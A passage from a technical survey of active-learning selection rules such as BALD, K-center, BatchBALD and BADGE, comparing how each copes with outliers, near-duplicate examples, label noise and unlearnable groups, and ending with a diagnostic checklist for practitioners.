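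The forecasts are also rough. For skin lesions, the fitted curves for random selection, K-center and entropy all level off at 100% accuracy, while the classifier reached only about 75% with the whole pool labeled. The forecasts may rank the methods correctly, but their exact numbers are unreliable.

K-center's results can also depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) tests methods that use features from large pretrained models to choose which medical images to label before any labels exist. The task is to outline structures in the images. For the spleen in 3D scans, random selection had an average score of 61.6 out of 100, while K-center scored 68.3, 59.8 and 47.9 with features from three different pretrained models. On thyroid ultrasound images, K-center was slightly worse than random selection with all three.

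This sensitivity matters for the aircraft signals because K-center used features that Wang and Wang's encoder had learned from the same kind of signal. Its success may have depended on those features, and another method could have done better with a different encoder. BALD also depends on features, through the classifier, but distances that don't affect the predictions need not affect its scores.

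The random baseline can also be misleading when much of the data is irrelevant. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) tests BALD on 3D biomedical images, which can be mostly empty background. Alongside ordinary random selection, it includes versions that direct a third or two-thirds of the choices to the foreground, where the structures of interest are. In one setting, the two-thirds version raised the average score over the labelling run from 76.7 to 82.3 out of 100. An acquisition function may therefore beat ordinary random selection on such images mainly by avoiding the background, which a much simpler rule could also do.

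The most direct test on ambiguous images is still the pool of artificial digits in Dirty-MNIST. An ensemble version of BALD did well there, but the test did not include K-center or dropout.

The final table lists the comparisons by the kind of difficulty in each dataset. "Tested" means the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

| Setting | Kind of difficulty | Which did better? | Was the cause tested? |
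|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft signals, Wang and Wang | Overlap or noise suspected | K-center; BALD was below a conventional network | No |
| WiFi signals, Wang and Wang | Clear boundaries assumed | BALD | No |
| Picture questions, Karamcheti and colleagues | Collective outliers | Neither consistently beat random selection | Yes, by deleting hard-to-learn examples |
| Ten-class images, Li and colleagues | None added | BALD | No |
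| Images with 43 to 200 classes, Li and colleagues | Many classes | K-center, by less than one point | No |
| Ten-class images, *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* | None added | BALD; no random baseline | No |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Munjal and colleagues | None added | No significant difference | Not applicable |
| CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, Munjal and colleagues | Random label noise | No reliable winner | Partly; the noise was unrelated to difficulty |
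| Classification, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* | Not identified | K-center | No |
| Animal sounds, *BioDCASE* | Varied field recordings | K-center beat random selection; BALD not included | No |
| Medical images, Machnio and colleagues | Uneven classes in three of four datasets | Entropy beat K-center; BALD not included | No |
| Spleen scans, *MedCAL-Bench* | No labels at the start | K-center or random selection, depending on the features | Yes, by changing the feature model |

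## What makes selection less prone to outliers and noise?

A replacement for BALD helps only if it addresses the reason BALD failed. For example, avoiding near-duplicates doesn't address wrong labels, and careful relabelling doesn't help with examples whose labels the model cannot learn to predict. Some remedies solve one problem but make another worse.

### Near-copies in a batch

Selecting the K highest-scoring images scores each one as if it were the only image to be labeled. Suppose four dropout passes give an image the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for a BALD score of 0.368 nats, and the pool also holds a near-copy with the same four values. Top-K selection counts the pair as 0.736 nats. But the first label already indicates which passes are right, so the second adds only 0.146 nats, for a total of 0.514.

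*BatchBALD* scores a batch of b examples as a whole, by the mutual information between all its labels and the parameters. Leaving out the inputs and the existing data, which every term depends on, the score is

H[y₁, …, y_b] − Σ_i E_θ( H[y_i | θ] ).

The first term is the entropy of the whole set of labels. The second is a sum because the labels are independent once the parameters are known. A greedy algorithm first picks the example with the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. An image with passes of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 scores only 0.193 alone, but its passes vary in a different pattern from the first image's, so it would add the full 0.193 to the joint score. The algorithm therefore picks it before the near-copy. The greedy batch's joint score is always at least 63% of the best possible.

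When the pool held three slightly noisy copies of each MNIST image, BALD did worse than random selection when selecting ten images at a time, while BatchBALD performed well. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD. BatchBALD also beat random selection on a 47-class set of letters and digits, where BALD did not.

The joint entropy is slow to compute. With ten classes, ten images have ten billion possible sets of labels, so the program has to estimate the entropy from samples after about the fourth image. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, timed the choice of 100 images from a pool of 10,000. BatchBALD took about 89 minutes and top-K selection took 0.2 seconds.

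Their alternative is as fast as top-K selection. It draws the batch at random, giving each example a chance proportional to its score raised to a power β. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) notes that a power of 0 gives uniformly random selection, and a large power almost always picks the examples in order of score. Sampling is justified because current scores are only a rough guide to which examples will be informative a few labels later. When Kirsch and colleagues labelled MNIST images one at a time, the order of the top 1% had partly reversed after about 50 labels, because similar images had already supplied the information. With each image repeated four times, random draws at β = 1 clearly beat top-K BALD and came close to BatchBALD, and draws at β = 8 beat both.

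Neither method removes outliers. An isolated outlier shares little information with the rest of the batch, so BatchBALD counts its score almost in full. In the Gaussian-process example, the ten useless labels at 10, 20, …, 100 have nearly the highest joint score possible for ten labels.

Random draws reduce the share of outliers selected, but only if β is small. In the heavy-tailed pool of 100,000, about 700 remote inputs each score 0.48. If the others averaged 0.02, top-K selection would fill its batches with remote inputs. At β = 1, remote inputs would make up about 14% of the draws, still 20 times their share of the pool. If the others all scored exactly 0.02, almost every draw at β = 8 would be remote. The setting that worked best on duplicates could therefore be a bad one for outliers. EPIG addresses the outlier problem directly by scoring information about predictions instead of parameters.

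Kirsch and colleagues also tried a pool of ambiguous images, in which random shapes hid some of the characters to be recognised. Adding randomness to the selection made little difference to BALD, but it largely fixed entropy sampling, which prefers the hidden characters. Randomness therefore seems to help most when the score is misleading, though the test had only three runs.

### Combining uncertainty with coverage

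*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity without a setting to tune. For each pool example, BADGE treats the network's predicted class as the correct label and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. This gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the label would cause in those weights. Any other label would produce a gradient at least as long, so the length is a conservative estimate of the example's influence.

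With two classes, the gradient's length is √2(1−p) times the length of the example's feature vector, where p is the probability of the predicted class. An example at p = 0.5 therefore has a gradient ten times as long as one at p = 0.95 if their feature vectors are equally long. BADGE then picks examples one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an example's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Confident examples have gradients near zero, and near-copies have similar gradients, so BADGE seldom picks many of either.

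Because it draws at random, this method is more likely than K-center greedy to pick points from dense regions. On the line with points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and a label at 0, a draw by squared distance picks the outlier 93% of the time. With 100 examples at each point from 0 to 4 and only one at 20, that probability falls to 12%, whereas K-center greedy would still pick the outlier every time.

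But BADGE uses one network's probabilities, so it can't tell an ambiguous example from an unfamiliar one, and an outlier with large features gets a long gradient. BADGE still matched BALD on the partly hidden characters, even though class overlap should hurt it. Perhaps the hidden characters were similar enough that picking a few made BADGE less likely to pick the rest.

Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with five other selection rules and random selection in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. BADGE had the best overall record. K-center often beat the uncertainty rules early but fell behind later. On harder data, K-center often did worse than random selection unless the network was convolutional. They attribute these worse results to poor features. They did not include BALD or add label noise, so their results show that BADGE is dependable on clean data but provide little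 evidence about noisy data.

*Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* combines BALD with a core-set. The method first labels spread-out examples. From then on, it takes the 300 examples with the highest BALD scores and keeps the 100 that overlap least with earlier picks. To stay away from the edges of the data, the first stage moves each far-off pick 10% of the way back towards the previous one and takes the nearest real example. This may not help with an isolated outlier. On the line, it would move the pick from 20 to 18, where the nearest example is still the one at 20.

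The results fit that explanation. The 10,000 repeated images lowered BALD's average accuracy by 8.2 points, but lowered that of the combined method in *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* by only 2.6. When 10,000 images had wrong labels, the combined method lost 5.8 points and BALD lost 6.6. (The noise test is on MNIST according to the paper's text, but the table is headed SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and its noise-free figures match the SVHN ones.) The combined method was more accurate than BALD throughout, but it protected mainly against duplicates.

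Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, start from a different complaint. The networks that dropout samples on MNIST cluster around a typical one and include few of the most accurate, so an example that separates them may not lead to a better classifier. Their method, Batch-BALanCe, works in four steps:

1. Draw pairs of networks by dropout or another sampling method.
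2. Count how often each pair predicts different classes on a separate unlabelled set.
3. Ignore pairs that differ on less than a threshold share of it.
4. Select examples whose labels would best tell the remaining pairs apart.

The threshold changes with the classifier's error on validation data, so smaller differences count as accuracy improves. For large batches, the method groups high-scoring examples by how much their information overlaps and takes one from each group.

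Two networks that disagree only about a rare outlier would fall below the threshold and add nothing to the outlier's score. If they also disagreed about many ordinary images, though, the outlier could still score well. An example on which both networks give every class the same probability scores zero, as it does under BALD. Zhang and colleagues report strong results on standard image datasets and on repeated MNIST, which is evidence about efficiency and duplicates more than about noise.

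Bae and colleagues, who proposed MaxHerding, later developed Uncertainty Herding, which adapts to the label budget. Like MaxHerding, it measures how well the labelled examples cover the pool, but it gives more weight to covering examples the model is uncertain about. With few labels, the weights are nearly equal and the method behaves like a coverage rule. As labels accumulate, it shrinks the distance over which one label covers others, and selection depends mostly on uncertainty. An isolated outlier covers only itself, so labelling it adds no more than its own uncertainty to the score. A dense region of overlapping classes is both uncertain and full of neighbours, and the weighting does not discourage selecting examples there.

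### A different source or measure of disagreement

If dropout passes disagree for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge, a better batch rule will not help much. The obvious alternative to dropout is to train several networks separately, which requires several training runs per round. An ensemble of three and a rule based on feature density both did well on the ambiguous digits of Dirty-MNIST. In Pop and Fulop's tests, combining three dropout networks improved on using one.

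An ensemble may also be better than dropout at finding outliers. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with photographs of house numbers. A random house number had a higher BALD score than a random CIFAR-10 image 83.5% of the time with dropout and 87.2% with an ensemble of five. This is useful for detecting unusual inputs, but in active learning it could send more of the labeling budget to images that are irrelevant to the classifier's task.

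The same paper replaces the BALD score with a measure that responds only to disagreement about the predicted class. For each pass, take the probability of that pass's favourite class and subtract the probability it gives to the class that the average prediction favours. The score is the mean of these differences:

(1/T) Σ_t ( max_c p_tc − p_tk ), where k is the likeliest class on average.

The score is zero if every pass favours the same class, however much the passes vary in confidence. The paper derives this score from the zero-one loss, which counts a prediction as right or wrong. BALD follows from the logarithmic loss in the same way.

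| Four passes | BALD score | Zero-one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.4 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

In active learning with dropout, the new measure had the best label efficiency on MNIST and two sets of medical images, ahead of BALD and a measure based on squared error. It also performed well on three other datasets. These results are averages of three runs on correctly labelled data. Hofman and colleagues explain that a label does little to improve accuracy when all the dropout passes already agree on the class.

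The last row of the table looks like an ambiguous example with a little dropout scatter. The new zero-one measure ranks it above the middle row, while BALD ranks it below. Around an even split, cutting the scatter to a tenth cuts the BALD score to a hundredth but the zero-one score only to a tenth. Where classes overlap, the new measure may therefore keep selecting examples for longer from a region that the model has already learned as well as it can. But it was worse at detecting the house numbers, at 70.1% with dropout, so it may select fewer outliers. A run on a pool like Dirty-MNIST would test the first prediction.

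### Wrong labels

The simplest protection against a careless label is to get another label for the same example. If labels are wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, taking the majority of five labels instead of three raises accuracy only from 78% to 84%. Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same 78% with an average of 2.4 labels instead of three.

Those labels could have gone to new examples. By the earlier measure for logistic regression, a boundary label with a 30% error rate carries 16% of the information of a correct one. The majority vote of three such labels on one example carries 32%, while three labels on different examples carry 48% in total. Labelling new examples should therefore work better for a learner that averages over many labels and knows the error rate. Relabelling makes more sense for a deep network that memorises individual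 mistakes, for rare examples with no similar ones to offset a wrong label, and for measuring the error rate.

Repeated labelling doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. The crowd workers who labelled sounds for Gupta and colleagues could answer "Unsure", and the researchers discarded workers who failed on easy control recordings, yet the majority vote was still wrong for some recordings. An option to skip therefore lets annotators flag doubt but doesn't catch errors they make confidently. Skips also need to be tracked. If an annotator skips a blurred image and the model learns nothing from the skip, the next batch may contain similar blurred images. And if the evaluation set leaves out everything that annotators skipped, the measured accuracy will overstate accuracy in real use.

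Gupta and colleagues' remedy changes both selection and training. For selection, they group pool examples with similar predictions and draw groups in proportion to their BALD scores. From each chosen group, they draw an example near the center, or almost at random if the model is still very uncertain. For training, they add a final layer that holds the probability of each recorded label given each true class. With ten classes and 30% of labels flipped, a network that is certain an image shows a 3 would predict the recorded label "3" with probability 0.7 and every other label with probability 0.033. A wrong label then affects the network's training much less. They remove the layer before using the classifier.

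This method outperformed BALD, K-center and random selection on four image datasets with 10% and 30% of labels flipped, averaged over 20 starting points. On MNIST, the extra layer improved every selection rule tested. Much of the protection therefore comes from training and doesn't depend on the selection rule. However, the flips were uniform, a pattern the layer can represent. Its single table of flip rates per class cannot describe annotators who make most of their mistakes on difficult images. Noise-Aware Active Sampling, which returns to regions whose labels look wrong, doesn't assume that flip rates depend only on class, but it showed only a small gain on human errors.

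### Groups that the model cannot learn

Labeling examples more than once doesn't help with collective outliers, because their original labels are usually correct. Deleting the least learnable examples did help in visual question answering, but finding them required labels for the whole pool.

A practitioner could try a weaker version with the labels already bought by sorting them into recognisable groups, holding back some of each group, and checking whether accuracy on the held-back examples rises as the group's labels accumulate. If it doesn't, the selection rule can take fewer examples from that group. This is only a suggestion, and the check will be unreliable for small groups. A model that answers 10% of a group's questions correctly would get all of 20 held-back questions wrong about 12% of the time. A group may also look unlearnable only because it has so few labels, as a class might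 at the start of any run. Capping the group's share is therefore safer than removing the group, and it leaves some labels for checking whether a larger model has begun to learn it.

### Finding out which failure it is

The following checks use about a hundred extra examples, a second annotator and part of the ordinary budget. Researchers have used some of the steps separately, but the full sequence is untested.

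1. Keep a random arm. Split the first few batches evenly between the rule and random selection, train one classifier on each half together with the starting labels, and compare them on a separate random sample. With 400 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, each result has a standard error of two points, so a small lead means little. Random baselines are standard in simulations. Afterwards, the final classifier can train on both halves.
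2. Inspect the top-scored examples. Mix 50 of them with 50 random ones, so that the person looking doesn't know which are which, and note near-copies, unreadable inputs, irrelevant material and missing skills. Karamcheti and colleagues identified their groups by inspection, though they used labels to choose what to inspect.
3. Have two people label all 100 independently. With two classes, annotators who are each wrong 30% of the time disagree on 42% of examples, and annotators who are wrong 2.5% of the time on 5%. That would be 21 of the 50 top-scored examples against two or three of the random ones. A careful third reading can then separate slips from real ambiguity, but no count of disagreements reveals mistakes that everyone makes. This step is untested as a guide to choosing a method.
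4. Compare distances. For each of the 100, measure the average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the pool, using features learned without labels. TypiClust uses this distance to select examples, but its value as a diagnostic is untested.
5. Change the method only if these checks point to a cause, and run the new one against the random arm as well. This step is also untested.

| What the checks find | Change to try | Evidence for the change |
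|---|---|---|
| Near-copies within batches | Random draws by score, or BatchBALD | Tested with added duplicates |
| Remote examples unlike future inputs | EPIG | Tested on heavy-tailed data and irrelevant digits |
| Disagreements that a careful reading settles | Repeated labels, or training that models the noise | Noise layer tested with uniform flips; repetition only calculated here |
| Disagreements that no reading settles | An ensemble, and an option to skip | Ensemble tested on ambiguous digits; skipping untested |
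| A group that stays wrong as its labels accumulate | A cap on the group's share, or a more capable model | Deletion tested with labels for the whole pool; cap untested |

If the checks find none of these and the rule still doesn't beat random selection, the practitioner can use the rest of the labeling budget on randomly chosen examples.
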